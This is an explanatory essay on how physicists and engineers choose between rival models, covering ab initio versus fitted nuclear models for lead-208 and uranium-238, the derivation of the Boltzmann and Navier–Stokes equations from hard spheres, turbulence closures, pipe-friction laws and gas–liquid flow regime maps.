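Lead-208 has 44 more neutrons than protons, and the extra neutrons extend slightly beyond the protons in a layer called the neutron skin. Its thickness depends on the pressure of neutron-rich matter, which also affects the size of neutron stars. Energy density functionals predict a wide range of thicknesses because physicists fit them to masses and radii that provide little information about the extra neutrons.

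In *Ab initio predictions link the neutron skin of 208Pb to nuclear forces* (2021), Hu, Jiang and colleagues started with a billion possible sets of the 17 constants. Over five rounds, they discarded sets that disagreed too much with data on nucleon scattering and nuclei up to oxygen-16, leaving 34. They weighted these by how well each reproduced the properties of calcium-48. They then calculated the properties of lead-208 with three many-body methods and used the differences between the methods to estimate the error.

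Hu and colleagues predicted that the neutron skin of lead-208 is 0.14 to 0.20 femtometres thick. The PREX experiment in the United States had measured 0.283, with an uncertainty of 0.071. The gap of about 1.5 standard deviations could easily be chance. Hu and colleagues could get a thicker skin by changing one of the contact forces, but this spoiled the agreement with nucleon scattering. Experiments on pairs of nucleons therefore constrain the surface of a nucleus with 208 of them. Neither the drop model nor the functionals provide this connection.

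PREX measured a tiny difference in how lead scatters electrons of opposite handedness, and physicists needed a nuclear model to convert this into a skin thickness. The PREX team used density functionals. Bonaiti and colleagues describe a later analysis that used ab initio calculations and got 0.187 femtometres from the same measurement. This removes most of the disagreement, but it's weak evidence for the ab initio prediction because the new analysis relies on the same kind of theory. The sister experiment on calcium-48 found a thin skin of 0.121 ± 0.035 femtometres, in line with ab initio calculations.

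### Heavier lead and uranium

*Ab Initio Nuclear Theory for Heavy Nuclei* (2026) points out that lead-208 is a relatively simple case, because its full shells make it spherical. The two newest calculations went further, one to nuclei that nobody has made and the other to deformed nuclei. Both used the chiral interaction 1.8/2.0 (EM), whose three-nucleon part was fitted only to nuclei with three and four nucleons.

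In *Structure of the doubly magic nuclei 208Pb and 266Pb*, Bonaiti, Hagen and Papenbrock (2025) first tested their method on two excited states of lead-208. Physicists interpret one as a vibration of the whole nucleus and the other as a single neutron that has moved to a higher orbit. Under the older approach, each would need its own model, but one calculation gave both energies in good agreement with experiment. The team then predicted that lead-266, which has 50 more neutrons than the heaviest lead isotope reached in experiments, has full shells and cannot hold another neutron.

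Their binding energies were less impressive. They estimated that the interaction overbinds lead-208 by 2 percent, or about 33 MeV. Specialised mass models, fitted to many measured nuclei, are typically off by about 1 MeV, and even the five-term liquid-drop formula is off by only 12 MeV.

Uranium-238 followed in August 2026. In *The iconic 238U*, Scalesi, Duguet and Somà (2026) calculated a binding energy of 1860.8 MeV against a measured 1801.7 MeV, an error of 3 percent. The liquid-drop formula is off by less than 3 MeV. An error of a few percent is roughly what the truncation estimate above implies, but it is far too large for predicting which heavy nuclei will decay and how. The calculated energy differences between neighbouring isotopes were much more accurate. The calculation also reproduced the nucleus's stretched shape, which the average force alone failed to do once the team made the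 calculation detailed enough.

With the 1.8/2.0 (EM) interaction, the calculated charge radius of uranium-238 was 5.4 percent too small, which makes the nucleus about 18 percent too dense. With a different chiral interaction, ΔNNLO_GO, the radius was only 0.4 percent too small. The team therefore used the first interaction for energies and the second for changes in radius between isotopes. Other groups calculate with many interactions to see how far the results spread. *Ab initio calculations of parity-violating electron scattering off 48Ca and 208Pb* (2026) used 38 interactions.

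Scalesi and colleagues could not model the fission isomer of uranium-238, a long-lived, stretched form of the nucleus like the one Strutinsky's method explained in americium-242. Their calculations were unreliable at such large deformations.

### Limits of one theory, or separate tools?

Physicists still use fitted models for most nuclei. Ma (2026), in *Frontier Questions and Emerging Directions in Nuclear Science and Technology*, credits ab initio methods with impressive success in light and medium-mass nuclei but calls global mass models and fission theories "indispensable" for superheavy ones. He lists macroscopic–microscopic models, which include Strutinsky's method, among the useful approaches. *The 2027-2034 Vision for Nuclear Physics in Canada* (2026) also expects "a large class of problems" to need models guided by data.

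One such problem is how colliding neutron stars make gold and uranium. *Reduced Order Modelling for Nuclear Linear Response and the Incompressibility of Pb-208* (2026) explains that simulations of this process need reaction and decay rates for several thousand neutron-rich isotopes, most of them unmeasured. According to Scalesi and colleagues, these rates come almost entirely from fitted models, whose reliability is hard to judge so far from the measured nuclei.

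Even so, some of the older models now look like approximations to a single theory. The case is strongest for the shell model, because the ab initio calculation starts from its orbits and physicists can derive its forces for many nuclei. The rotating nucleus of the collective model also emerges from the nuclear forces, at least in neon.

The liquid-drop formula is a harder case. Physicists can use ab initio theory to calculate the 16 MeV per nucleon in its first term by considering matter with no surface and no electrical repulsion. Hu and colleagues did so and found good agreement with the accepted value. They had used the energies of oxygen-16 and calcium-48 to select their constants, so the result isn't a prediction purely from the forces between a few nucleons. Still, it explains much of what the formula leaves unexplained. The fitted formula is still the better way to get the mass of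 a heavy nucleus, because its coefficients do not depend on a delicate cancellation between large energies.

Older models can also help explain new results. Density-functional calculations had shown that the neutron skin of lead-208 is related to how easily an electric field pulls its protons and neutrons apart, once one accounts for the extra energy a nucleus has when it contains unequal numbers of them. Bonaiti and colleagues recount that physicists explained this relation with the droplet model, a refinement of the liquid drop, and that ab initio calculations later gave the same relation. The agreement between such different methods is a good reason to trust the relation.

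Density functionals remain an independent tool because nobody has derived an accurate one from chiral forces. *Reduced Order Modelling* describes them as still the most general framework for calculating nuclear properties across the whole range of nuclei.

A sceptic such as Morrison could reply that chiral theory has brought its own inconsistent models. The two interactions in the uranium calculation give the same nucleus two different radii, and at most one can be right. But this disagreement is milder than the one between a fluid and a set of orbits. Both interactions describe nucleons exchanging pions. They differ in their constants, in how they cut off short distances and in whether they treat the excited nucleon as a separate particle. The theory implies that such differences should shrink as physicists add higher orders. If they don't, *What is ab initio in nuclear theory?* recommends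 doubting the assumptions, and it concedes that the method does not guarantee a strict limit on the error or that results will approach the truth.

According to the same review, physicists will probably keep using a "tower" of effective theories even if they one day calculate nuclei directly from quarks. The theories below the chiral theory have lower resolution. One leaves out pions and describes very slow nucleons, and others describe collective motion such as rotation. Each covers a narrower range of energies than the one above it but may describe that range more clearly. To unify the tower, physicists have to calculate the constants of each theory from the more detailed one above it. They have done this by computer for some pion-nucleon couplings, but the contact forces in working calculations still come from experiments.

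## Which equations describe a fluid, and where does each stop working?

Physicists describe a gas at three levels of detail. They can track every molecule, use an equation for how many molecules have each velocity, or treat the gas as continuous matter. The assumptions of these levels conflict, but in 2025 three mathematicians announced a proof that, for one idealised gas, the two coarser descriptions follow from the molecular one.

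### Three descriptions of a gas

In the simplest molecular model, the molecules are hard spheres that obey Newton's laws. Each flies in a straight line until it hits another, and the collision changes both velocities but keeps the total momentum and energy the same. These laws are reversible, so a film of the spheres played backwards would still show motion that obeys them. But a cubic centimetre of air at sea level holds about 25 billion billion molecules, and nobody can calculate the path of each.

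In 1872 Ludwig Boltzmann replaced the individual molecules with a function f(t, x, v), the density of molecules that are at place x with velocity v at time t. In the Boltzmann equation, f changes because molecules move and because they collide:

∂f/∂t + v·∇f = sum over collisions of [f(v′) f(w′) − f(v) f(w)]

The left side of the equation describes molecules moving from place to place. On the right, the first product counts collisions that leave a molecule with velocity v, and the second counts collisions that change a molecule's velocity from v to another value. The sum weights each kind of collision by how often such pairs meet.

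Multiplying two values of f is right only if the velocities of two molecules about to collide are independent. Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues (*Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics*, 2026) call this the chaos assumption. Boltzmann used it to derive the H-theorem, which states that the entropy of the gas, −∫ f log f, never falls. The entropy stops rising only when the velocities follow the same bell curve everywhere.

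Josef Loschmidt objected in 1876 that reversible laws should not give an irreversible equation. If all the molecules reversed direction at once, the gas would retrace its path and its entropy would fall.

The mathematician Mark Kac later invented a toy model of this puzzle. It has 1,000 white balls on a ring, one at each position, and 100 of the gaps between positions are marked at random. At every tick, each ball moves one place clockwise and changes colour if it crosses a marked gap. The rule is reversible, because moving the balls back anticlockwise undoes each step.

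If we assume, in the spirit of Boltzmann, that one in ten balls of each colour is always about to cross a mark, the surplus of white balls shrinks by a fifth at every tick, from 1,000 to 800 to 640, and is about 12 after 20 ticks. The actual ring usually behaves much like this at first. But after 1,000 ticks every ball has crossed all 100 marks, so each has changed colour an even number of times and is white again, whereas the assumption predicts an even mix forever. The assumption fails because the balls meet the same marks again.

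The Navier–Stokes equations leave out molecules altogether and give the fluid a density, a velocity and a temperature at every point. For a fluid of constant density ρ, the main equation is Newton's second law applied to a small parcel:

ρ(∂u/∂t + u·∇u) = −∇p + μ∇²u

The left side is mass times acceleration, p is the pressure and μ is the viscosity. The last term is friction between neighbouring parts of the fluid that move at different speeds, and it makes the equation irreversible. If we reverse both time and the velocity u, only the friction term changes sign. Without friction we get the Euler equations, which are reversible as long as the flow is smooth.

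Molecules also make it hard to define the density "at a point". A cube of sea-level air one micrometre across contains about 25 million molecules, and random motion changes that number by around 0.02 percent, so the cube has a fairly definite density. A cube ten nanometres across contains about 25 molecules, and the number varies by about five, or 20 percent.

### The Knudsen number

The Knudsen number is a molecule's mean free path between collisions, λ, divided by the size of the flow, such as the width of a pipe or the length of a wing. If it is small, molecules collide many times before they cross the flow, so each small region settles close to a bell curve and the continuous description works. The usual thresholds are:

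| Knudsen number | Type of flow | Usual description |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | Continuum | Navier–Stokes, with the gas at rest against the walls |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | Slip | Navier–Stokes, with the gas sliding along the walls |
| 0.1 to 10 | Transitional | Boltzmann equation |
| Above 10 | Free-molecular | Molecules hit the object but hardly ever each other |

Some engineers put the first threshold at 0.001, and a calculation of flow through a narrow channel shows why. Molecules that reach a wall last collided about one mean free path away, where the gas is already moving. The gas next to the wall therefore slides along it at roughly the mean free path times the rate at which the speed increases away from the wall. Between two flat plates, this slip raises the total flow by a fraction of about six times the Knudsen number, so leaving it out causes an error of about 6 percent at a Knudsen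 number of 0.01 and 0.6 percent at 0.001. Which threshold to use depends on the error one can accept.

The next table gives the Knudsen number for an airliner, a tiny channel and a spacecraft returning to Earth, using standard values for the atmosphere. Air density above 100 kilometres varies with the sun's activity, so the last rows are rough.

| Flow | Mean free path | Knudsen number | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
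| Airliner wing, 5 m from front to back, at 11 km | 0.22 micrometres | 0.00000004 | Continuum |
| Channel 1 micrometre high, at sea level | 0.066 micrometres | 0.066 | Slip |
| Capsule 4 m wide, at 100 km | 0.14 m | 0.036 | Slip |
| Same capsule, at 120 km | 3.3 m | 0.8 | Transitional |
| Same capsule, at 160 km | 53 m | 13 | Free-molecular |

The capsule passes through every type of flow on its way down. Even at a single altitude, the type of flow depends on the part of the capsule. At 100 kilometres, a sensor one centimetre wide sticking out of the capsule has a Knudsen number of 14.

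The Boltzmann equation works at any Knudsen number, but only if the gas is dilute. It includes only collisions between two molecules at a time and assumes that the two were independent beforehand. This is reasonable in sea-level air, where molecules fill about 0.06 percent of the space. In liquid nitrogen they fill more than 40 percent, so each one is always interacting with several neighbours. The Boltzmann equation fails there, and the mean free path is no longer a very useful quantity. The Navier–Stokes equations still describe liquid nitrogen and water very well, so the Boltzmann equation, though more detailed, does not cover every fluid that they do.

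### Why extra terms can make a model worse

Sydney Chapman and David Enskog independently found a way to get from the Boltzmann equation to the fluid equations in the 1910s. Write Kn for the Knudsen number and measure distances in units of the flow's size. The collision term then has a factor 1/Kn in front of it, and one looks for a solution of the form

f = f₀ + Kn f₁ + Kn² f₂ + …

When Kn is tiny, collisions dominate, so f₀ must be a distribution that collisions leave unchanged. This is a bell curve centred on the local velocity of the gas, with a width that depends on the local temperature. Collisions conserve mass, momentum and energy, so adding up these quantities over all velocities removes the collision term and leaves equations for density, velocity and temperature. Using f₀ alone gives the Euler equations, in which the gas pushes equally in all directions and has no friction.

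The next term, f₁, distorts the bell curve in proportion to how quickly velocity and temperature change from place to place. This adds friction and heat conduction, which gives the Navier–Stokes equations. The method also gives the viscosity, which engineers otherwise have to measure. The viscosity of a dilute gas does not depend on its density, because halving the density halves the number of molecules that carry momentum, but each one carries it twice as far. James Clerk Maxwell had predicted this in 1860 with a simpler argument, found it surprising and later confirmed it by experiment.

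The term f₂ contains second derivatives and products of gradients. It gives the Burnett equations, which date from 1935. They should be more accurate than the Navier–Stokes equations, and sometimes they are. For example, the Navier–Stokes equations make strong shock waves too thin, and the Burnett equations can improve on this. But the Burnett equations can also be unstable.

A simple model shows how this happens. Suppose particles sit still and jump left or right at random times, with jump lengths that vary in the same way as the free paths of molecules. If the density of particles forms a gentle wave, the jumps gradually flatten it. Let q be 2π times the average jump length divided by the wavelength. The wave then decays at the rate

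q²/(1 + q²) = q² − q⁴ + q⁶ − …

where one unit of time is the average wait between jumps. The first term alone is ordinary diffusion, and plays the part of the Navier–Stokes equations. Adding the second term resembles the Burnett step.

| Wavelength, in average jumps | Exact rate | One term | Two terms | Three terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 0.0099 | 0.0100 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| 13 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
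| 3.1 | 0.8 | 4 | −12 | 52 |

For long waves, each extra term improves the result. For the shortest wave in the table, one term makes the wave decay too fast, which is wrong but harmless. Two terms give a negative decay rate, so the wave grows more than 100,000-fold in the time a particle takes to jump once. Rounding errors always contain some short waves, which soon swamp the calculation even if the intended flow is perfectly smooth.

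In 1982 Alexander Bobylev showed that short waves grow in the Burnett equations. Researchers have since proposed several modified versions that suppress the growth, but engineers mostly use the Navier–Stokes equations until they become inaccurate, then simulate a sample of the molecules. The expansion that produces the Burnett equations has the same limitation as the one for nuclear forces, where each order improves the result only while the momentum stays well below the breakdown scale.

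### Hilbert's sixth problem

The Chapman–Enskog method starts from the Boltzmann equation, so it takes the chaos assumption for granted. As part of the sixth problem on his 1900 list, David Hilbert asked for a rigorous derivation of the laws of continuous matter from atoms. Deng, Hani and Ma (2025), in *Hilbert's sixth problem*, announced that they had completed one for a gas of hard spheres.

The derivation takes two limits. In the first, called the kinetic limit, the number of spheres N grows and their diameter d shrinks to zero while Nd² (in three dimensions) stays at a fixed value α. Since α measures how often a sphere collides, the mean free path stays roughly constant. This limit should give the Boltzmann equation. In the second limit, α grows without bound, so the Knudsen number goes to zero and the fluid equations should appear.

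Mathematicians had already made good progress on the second limit, but the first was harder. Oscar Lanford proved it in 1975, though only for a small fraction of the average time between collisions, according to Bodineau and colleagues. In sea-level air, that is well under a ten-billionth of a second. To describe a fluid, the proof must hold for much longer, because about α collisions must happen in each unit of time and α goes to infinity.

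The obstacle to deriving Boltzmann's equation from Newton's laws resembles the one in Kac's ring. Kenig (2026), in *On particles and waves*, recounts that Boltzmann thought the derivation would work only if particles did not collide repeatedly. Two spheres that have collided before, directly or through a chain of other spheres, are no longer independent. Over a long time, this can happen in a huge number of ways.

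Deng, Hani and Ma first solved this in *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard sphere dynamics* (2024) for spheres in open space, where a group of spheres eventually flies apart and stops colliding. The 2025 paper deals with a periodic box, where a sphere that leaves through one wall comes back through the opposite one, so a few spheres can collide any number of times.

Both proofs represent the history of collisions as a diagram. A loop in the diagram means that some spheres met again, which requires their paths to line up very closely, and the probability of this shrinks as a power of d. But the number of possible diagrams grows quickly, and one coincidence can make several loops at once. Both proofs therefore cut each diagram into small pieces, in an order chosen so that the small probabilities outweigh the number of diagrams.

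The 2025 paper derives the Boltzmann equation for as long as that equation has a well-behaved solution. It then combines this result with earlier work on the second limit to get the compressible Euler equations and, for a gas close to equilibrium, the incompressible Navier–Stokes equations together with an equation for heat. The spheres must start out almost independent, and the fluid equations must have a smooth solution over the period covered. Bodineau and colleagues point out that shock waves violate the smoothness condition.

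The limits are also far from any real gas. Apart from an unspecified constant, the theorem requires α to be much smaller than the square root of log|log d|, with lengths measured in units of the box. For air molecules in a box one metre across, that square root is about 1.75, while α is more than three million. Even α = 10 would require spheres whose diameter has more than 10⁴³ zeros after the decimal point. The condition is probably much stricter than necessary, but Deng and colleagues say it seems hard to improve with their methods. The theorem therefore establishes what the equations converge to, but doesn't give a useful estimate of the error for the air in a room.

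Experts have taken the proof seriously. Bodineau and colleagues, who have worked on the problem for years, wrote a detailed exposition of the 2024 argument, and Deng won a Fields Medal in 2026 partly for this work. But neither means that a referee has checked every step of the 2025 paper, which Bodineau and colleagues still described as a preprint.

Deng, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from dynamics of short-range potentials*, replace the hard spheres with particles that repel each other at short distances. Collisions between these particles take time, so three or more can interact at once. Deng, Jiang and Wu also describe a preprint that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026, which allows some attraction as well but gives no rate of convergence. Both papers cover only the step from Newton's laws to the Boltzmann equation. Forces that weaken with distance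 but never vanish, like those between real molecules, remain an open problem.

The philosopher of science Shan Gao argued soon after the 2025 announcement that Hilbert's problem is still unsolved. The spheres fill a fraction of about αd of the space, which goes to zero, so Gao (2025), in *Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"*, concludes that the proof is about a "rescaled gas" and not a real, dense fluid. Gao is right about the scope, and the 2024 paper claims a solution only for a rarefied gas of hard spheres. Gao also objects that the chaos assumption collapses once α goes to infinity. That would be a problem if the spheres stayed the same size, because they would run out of room, but in the proof d shrinks so much faster than α grows that the gas becomes ever more dilute.

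For dense gases and liquids, Bodineau and colleagues say that a direct derivation is "far from being understood". They say mathematicians have complete results only for particles that also receive random kicks. The Navier–Stokes equations for water therefore still rest on conservation laws, a plausible assumption about friction, and many measurements.

The proof shows that reversible molecular laws and an irreversible equation for the gas can both hold. The irreversibility depends on the starting condition, though, so Quanta Magazine's *Epic Effort to Ground Physics in Math* (2025) overstates the result a little in crediting it with illuminating why time cannot flow in reverse. If the spheres are independent at noon, the same theorem applied to the reversed motion implies that entropy was also higher before noon. Explaining why real gases do not behave like this requires some further fact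 about the past.

### Rival models of turbulence

The Knudsen number of the flow over an airliner's wing is so small that nobody doubts the Navier–Stokes equations apply. Engineers nevertheless use several conflicting models of this flow, because it is turbulent and solving the equations in full would take too much computation. A full solution would have to include every eddy, from metres across down to a small fraction of a millimetre.

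Calculations of turbulent flow usually give only the average flow. Suppose the wind at some point alternates between 8 and 12 metres per second. Its average speed is 10, and the square of that is 100, but the average of the squared speeds is 104. The acceleration term in the Navier–Stokes equations contains products of velocities, so the averaged equations contain an extra quantity like this difference of 4. The average speed does not determine this quantity, which would be zero in a steady wind of 10 metres per second. One can derive an equation for it, but that equation contains averages of three velocities multiplied together, the equation for those contains averages of four, and so on. Solving the averaged equations therefore requires an assumption, called a turbulence closure, that ends this sequence.

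Most closures assume that the eddies act like additional viscosity. In the k–ε model, the additional viscosity (divided by the density) is 0.09 k²/ε, where k is the energy of the fluctuations and ε is the rate at which this energy turns into heat. Two more equations determine k and ε, and the model's developers fitted its five constants to simple flows. The k–ω model uses k/ω instead, where ω is roughly the rate at which the eddies turn over. The SST model, another popular closure, uses k–ω near walls and k–ε further out, and limits the additional viscosity.

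A standard test is air flowing over a downward step, like wind blowing off a kerb. The air separates at the edge, swirls behind the step and meets the floor again further along. In 1985 David Driver and Lee Seegmiller of NASA measured the distance from the step to where the air meets the floor again as about 6.3 times the step's height. The standard k–ε model typically gives between 5 and 5.5, while the SST model gives about 6.5.

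This does not make SST the best closure for every flow, and a single model can need different constants for different flows. With its standard constants, the k–ε model predicts fairly well how fast a flat jet of air widens, but it makes a round jet widen about a quarter too quickly. Engineers can correct the round jet by raising one constant from 1.44 to 1.60, but this spoils the prediction for the flat jet. The two versions are factually inconsistent in Lisciandra and Korbmacher's sense, since they differ only in the value of that constant. Both jets are turbulent air at a tiny Knudsen number, so engineers can't use that number to choose between the versions.

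In some flows, turbulence does not act like an additional viscosity. When air flows turbulently along a straight pipe with a square cross-section, it also drifts towards the corners at one or two percent of its speed along the pipe. The closures above predict no drift. Other closures drop the additional viscosity, give each component of the fluctuations its own equation, and do predict the drift. This disagreement makes it harder to accept Morrison's view that turbulence models have basically compatible assumptions. However, the closures that predict the drift need more computation and are not reliably better for other flows.

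## How do engineers decide which model to use?

Engineers can use the Knudsen number to decide whether to treat a gas as continuous matter. It is a dimensionless group, a unitless combination of physical quantities whose size indicates which effects are important. Engineers use many such groups, along with charts, error margins and a good deal of judgement.

### Six quantities and one curve

Suppose an engineer wants to know how much pressure it takes to push a fluid through a long, straight, smooth pipe. The pressure drop Δp depends on the fluid's density ρ, viscosity μ and average speed V, and on the pipe's length L and diameter D. Testing every combination of ten values for each variable would take 100,000 experiments.

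Dimensional analysis shortens the work because physical laws don't depend on our choice of units. Its main result, the Buckingham theorem, says that if an equation relates n quantities whose units combine k basic ones, one can rewrite it as an equation relating n − k dimensionless groups. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Buckingham Pi Theorem in Dimensional Analysis* notes that Edgar Buckingham gets the credit for his 1914 paper, although A. Vaschy had published the theorem in 1892 and D. Riabouchinsky in 1911.

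The pipe has six quantities, whose units combine mass, length and time, so there are three groups. To find one of them, the engineer looks for powers that make DᵃVᵇρᶜμᵈ free of units:

- mass: c + d = 0
- time: b + d = 0
- length: a + b − 3c − d = 0

Setting d = −1 makes a, b and c all equal to 1. The result is the Reynolds number, Re = ρVD/μ, which compares the fluid's tendency to keep moving with its internal friction. The same method gives Δp/(ρV²) and L/D. Every metre of a long uniform pipe has the same pressure drop, so Δp must be proportional to L, and the equation becomes

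Δp = f × (L/D) × ½ρV²

where the friction factor f depends only on Re. The engineer now needs one curve, which ten experiments could sketch. The curve also carries over between fluids. Air at 0.75 metres per second has about the same Reynolds number as water at 0.05 in the same pipe, and so the same friction factor.

### Two friction laws

At low Reynolds numbers the fluid moves in smooth parallel layers, called laminar flow, and the Navier–Stokes equations give a Darcy friction factor of f = 64/Re. At high Reynolds numbers the flow is usually turbulent, and engineers use formulas fitted to measurements. The Blasius law, f = 0.3164/Re^0.25, works well for smooth pipes up to a Reynolds number of about 100,000.

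The table applies both laws to water in a pipe 2 centimetres wide.

| Speed (m/s) | Reynolds number | Laminar law (pascals per metre) | Turbulent law (pascals per metre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.10 | 2,000 | 8.0 | 11.8 |
| 0.15 | 3,000 | 12.0 | 24.0 |
| 0.50 | 10,000 | 40 | 198 |

At 0.05 metres per second the flow is laminar, and the pressure drop is 4 pascals per metre. At 0.5 metres per second the flow is normally turbulent, and the drop is 198 pascals per metre, about fifty times as much for ten times the flow. An engineer who kept using the laminar law at that speed would choose a pump that supplies only a fifth of the pressure needed. At 0.15 metres per second the laminar and turbulent laws differ by a factor of two, and either could be right.

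The two curves cross at a Reynolds number of about 1,190, but the flow doesn't change there. According to *Self-Replication of Turbulent Puffs* (2025), turbulence can sustain itself in a pipe only above about 2,040. So an engineer cannot use the crossing point as the boundary between these models.

### A boundary that depends on history

Reynolds found that friction between the laminar and turbulent regimes was "either indefinite or very complex", according to *Kolmogorovian turbulence in transitional pipe flows* (2017). In *Experimental investigation of laminar turbulent intermittency in pipe flow* (2010), Samanta, de Lozar and Hof reported that undisturbed water in their glass pipe stayed laminar up to a Reynolds number of 8,000. A small obstacle in the pipe triggered turbulence at a Reynolds number about 1,500 higher than a large one did. They concluded that above 2,000 the measured friction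 factor can fall anywhere between the laminar and turbulent laws, depending on the disturbance and on where one measures.

*Deterministic and stochastic aspects of the transition to turbulence* (2014) gives 100,000 as the highest Reynolds number recorded for laminar pipe flow. At that value, the two laws' predictions differ by a factor of about 28.

Between the ranges where the laminar and turbulent friction laws apply, patches of turbulence travel down the pipe with laminar fluid between them. Cerbus and Mullin (2021), in *Driving determines the dynamics in transitional pipe flows*, calculated the turbulent share of the pipe by treating the measured friction as a weighted average of the two laws. They started with fully turbulent water and suddenly slowed it down. When a raised tank drove the flow at constant pressure, the turbulence died out below a Reynolds number of 2,000. When syringe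 pumps drove it at constant speed, some turbulence survived down to about 1,750. The pumped pipe was narrower than the others, but two gravity-driven pipes of different widths behaved alike, which suggests that width did not cause the difference.

A flow can switch back and forth between laminar and turbulent by itself. *Prandtl-Tietjens intermittency in transitional pipe flows* (2021) describes a gravity-driven pipe in which an obstacle triggered turbulence at a Reynolds number of about 4,000. The turbulence raised the friction and slowed the flow, so the obstacle stopped triggering turbulence. Once the turbulent patch had left the pipe, the flow sped up and the cycle began again.

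### Margins and cautious choices

Engineers usually choose a model by convention. The software described in FluidFlow's *Friction losses and the Reynolds Number* warns users when the Reynolds number is between 2,100 and 3,100, and lets them change those limits. Pipe Flow's *Reynolds Numbers* puts the limits at 2,100 and 4,000 and recommends interpolating between the laminar and turbulent laws in that range. For a smooth pipe at a Reynolds number of 3,500, the turbulent law gives a friction factor of 0.041 and straight-line interpolation gives 0.037, so the choice of convention changes the result by about 10 percent.

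In *critical zone friction factor*, a chemical engineer posting as katmar warns that a formula that gives a single value in the critical zone makes computing easier but does not make the friction definite. He advises avoiding the zone altogether, for example by choosing a different pipe size.

When water in a pipe could be either laminar or turbulent, the engineer picks whichever law makes the design safer, which depends on what could go wrong. An engineer choosing a pump should assume turbulence, because turbulent flow takes more pressure to drive. But at a Reynolds number of 3,000, turbulent water also carries heat away from the wall about five times as well as laminar water, so an engineer checking that the pipe will cool a machine should assume laminar flow. A careful engineer might make both assumptions in the same design. They are inconsistent, but each is the safer assumption for its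 own calculation.

This works only for quantities that stay between their laminar and turbulent values. Samanta and colleagues point out that pressure and flow fluctuate markedly more when laminar and turbulent patches alternate than when the flow is fully turbulent. An engineer who used both laws to check a pipe for vibration could therefore miss the worst case.

Even far from the boundary, the friction laws are approximate. Moody (1944), in *Friction Factors for Pipe Flow*, drew the chart that engineers still use for rough pipes, and estimated that its values were accurate to within about 5 percent for smooth tubing and 10 percent for commercial steel. To use it, engineers need the height of the bumps on the pipe wall, which nobody could then measure mechanically. But in one of Moody's examples, with water flowing at 1.8 metres per second through a cast-iron pipe 15 centimetres wide, doubling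 the assumed roughness raises the friction by only about 15 percent.

Moody's estimates are for new, clean pipes. If deposits narrow a smooth pipe by 5 percent, pushing the same turbulent flow through it takes about 28 percent more pressure. Engineers therefore add a safety factor by choosing a pump stronger than the calculation requires. Solving the equation behind Moody's chart more precisely does not remove the need for this margin. Goudar and Sonnad (2008), in *Comparison of the iterative approximations of the Colebrook-White equation*, found a formula that matches the equation to within about a ten-billionth of a percent, but the equation itself is off by several percent for real pipes.

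### Maps for gas and liquid together

Oil wells, boilers and refrigerators have pipes that carry gas and liquid at once. The two can flow in several patterns, and engineers often use a different model for each, so they have to predict the pattern first. In a horizontal pipe, slow liquid runs along the bottom with the gas above it (stratified flow). Faster gas raises waves, and if these reach the top of the pipe, the gas drives plugs of liquid along (slug flow). Very fast gas pushes the liquid into a ring around the wall (annular flow), and fast liquid breaks the gas into bubbles.

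For gas and liquid flowing together in a pipe, engineers decide with a regime map, a chart divided into areas for the different flow patterns. *Universal gas liquid flow pattern map* (2023) lists the map J. M. Mandhane and colleagues published in 1974 among the most popular. The axes of the 1974 map are the superficial velocities of the liquid and the gas, meaning the speed each would have if it filled the pipe alone. FluidFlow's *Two phase flow regimes in gas liquid pipes* puts stratified flow at liquid velocities below about 0.3 metres per second and gas velocities of 0.6 to 3 metres per second.

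People draw these boundaries through experiments with particular pipes and fluids. For example, the map in F-Chart Software's *Horizontal Flow Map 3* is for air and water in a tube 2.6 centimetres wide. In 1976 Yehuda Taitel and Abraham Dukler instead calculated the boundaries from simple physics, which shows how far they can move. Gas speeds up as it passes over a wave, so its pressure drops and it sucks the wave upwards, while gravity pulls the wave down. In a pipe half full of liquid, Taitel and Dukler's formula has the wave winning when the gas moves faster than

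½ √(0.39 gD(ρ_L − ρ_G)/ρ_G)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and ρ_L and ρ_G are the densities of the liquid and the gas. The ½ in front is a plausible guess, and a different guess would move the whole boundary.

| Pipe width | Gas above the water | Gas speed at which stratified flow ends |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 cm | Air at 1 atmosphere | 4.5 m/s |
| 30 cm | Air at 1 atmosphere | 15.5 m/s |
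| 30 cm | Air at 50 atmospheres | 2.1 m/s |

Someone who used a laboratory map for the wide pipe at 50 atmospheres would expect calm stratified flow at 3 metres per second but might get slugs of water hitting the bends. According to Thermopedia, Taitel and Dukler used dimensionless groups as axes so that their map would apply to more pipes and fluids.

Dimensional analysis also shows why no flat map can be complete. The flow pattern depends on at least nine quantities: two speeds, two densities, two viscosities, surface tension, gravity and pipe diameter. These reduce to six dimensionless groups, or seven with the slope of the pipe, but a flat map can show only two. Its makers have to assume that the others hardly matter or stay roughly constant.

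### How well do the maps work?

Most available accuracy figures are for programs that learn the boundaries between flow patterns from data, not for the classic maps. Guillén-Rondon and Pereya (2018), in *Support Vector Machine Application for Multiphase Flow Pattern Prediction*, reported 97 percent accuracy on data pooled from several experiments. *A Predictive Model for Steady-State Multiphase Pipe Flow* (2019) reports 96 percent accuracy for horizontal pipes and 87 percent for uphill pipes, but poor results for downhill flow.

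Such programs would probably score lower on a new pipeline. One experimenter, Mukherjee, labeled the patterns in the 2019 data, so the program learned where he saw the boundaries. Its map differed from his mostly where there were no data points, which is also where an engineer would most need help.

*Probabilistic approach of a flow pattern map* replaces sharp boundaries between flow patterns with the probability of each of four patterns. This represents blurred boundaries more accurately, but the probabilities depend on their data. The project used 7,702 measured points from 22 authors and 59,674 points from an existing simulation program, so most of its evidence about where the patterns change came from another model.

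Engineers have to choose the variables before they apply the Buckingham theorem, and the theorem doesn't help them choose. MIT OpenCourseWare's instructions begin with thinking about which variables are important and end with comparing the result with experiments. If an engineer leaves viscosity out of the pipe problem, the theorem still gives an answer, one in which the friction factor is the same at every speed. That is nearly true for very rough pipes at high speed but badly wrong for smooth ones.

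### Letting a program choose

Many researchers now train programs to choose between turbulence closures, the rival assumptions that engineers use to calculate average flow, and have mostly stopped expecting one closure to work best for every flow. *Progressive Mixture-of-Experts with autoencoder routing for continual RANS turbulence modelling* (2026) describes a simple, universal closure as hard to achieve, and proposes a collection of specialised closures with a learned program that assigns each flow to the right one. *A generalisable data-augmented turbulence model with progressive and interpretable corrections* (2025) warns that learned corrections can make a closure worse in regions where it was already accurate.

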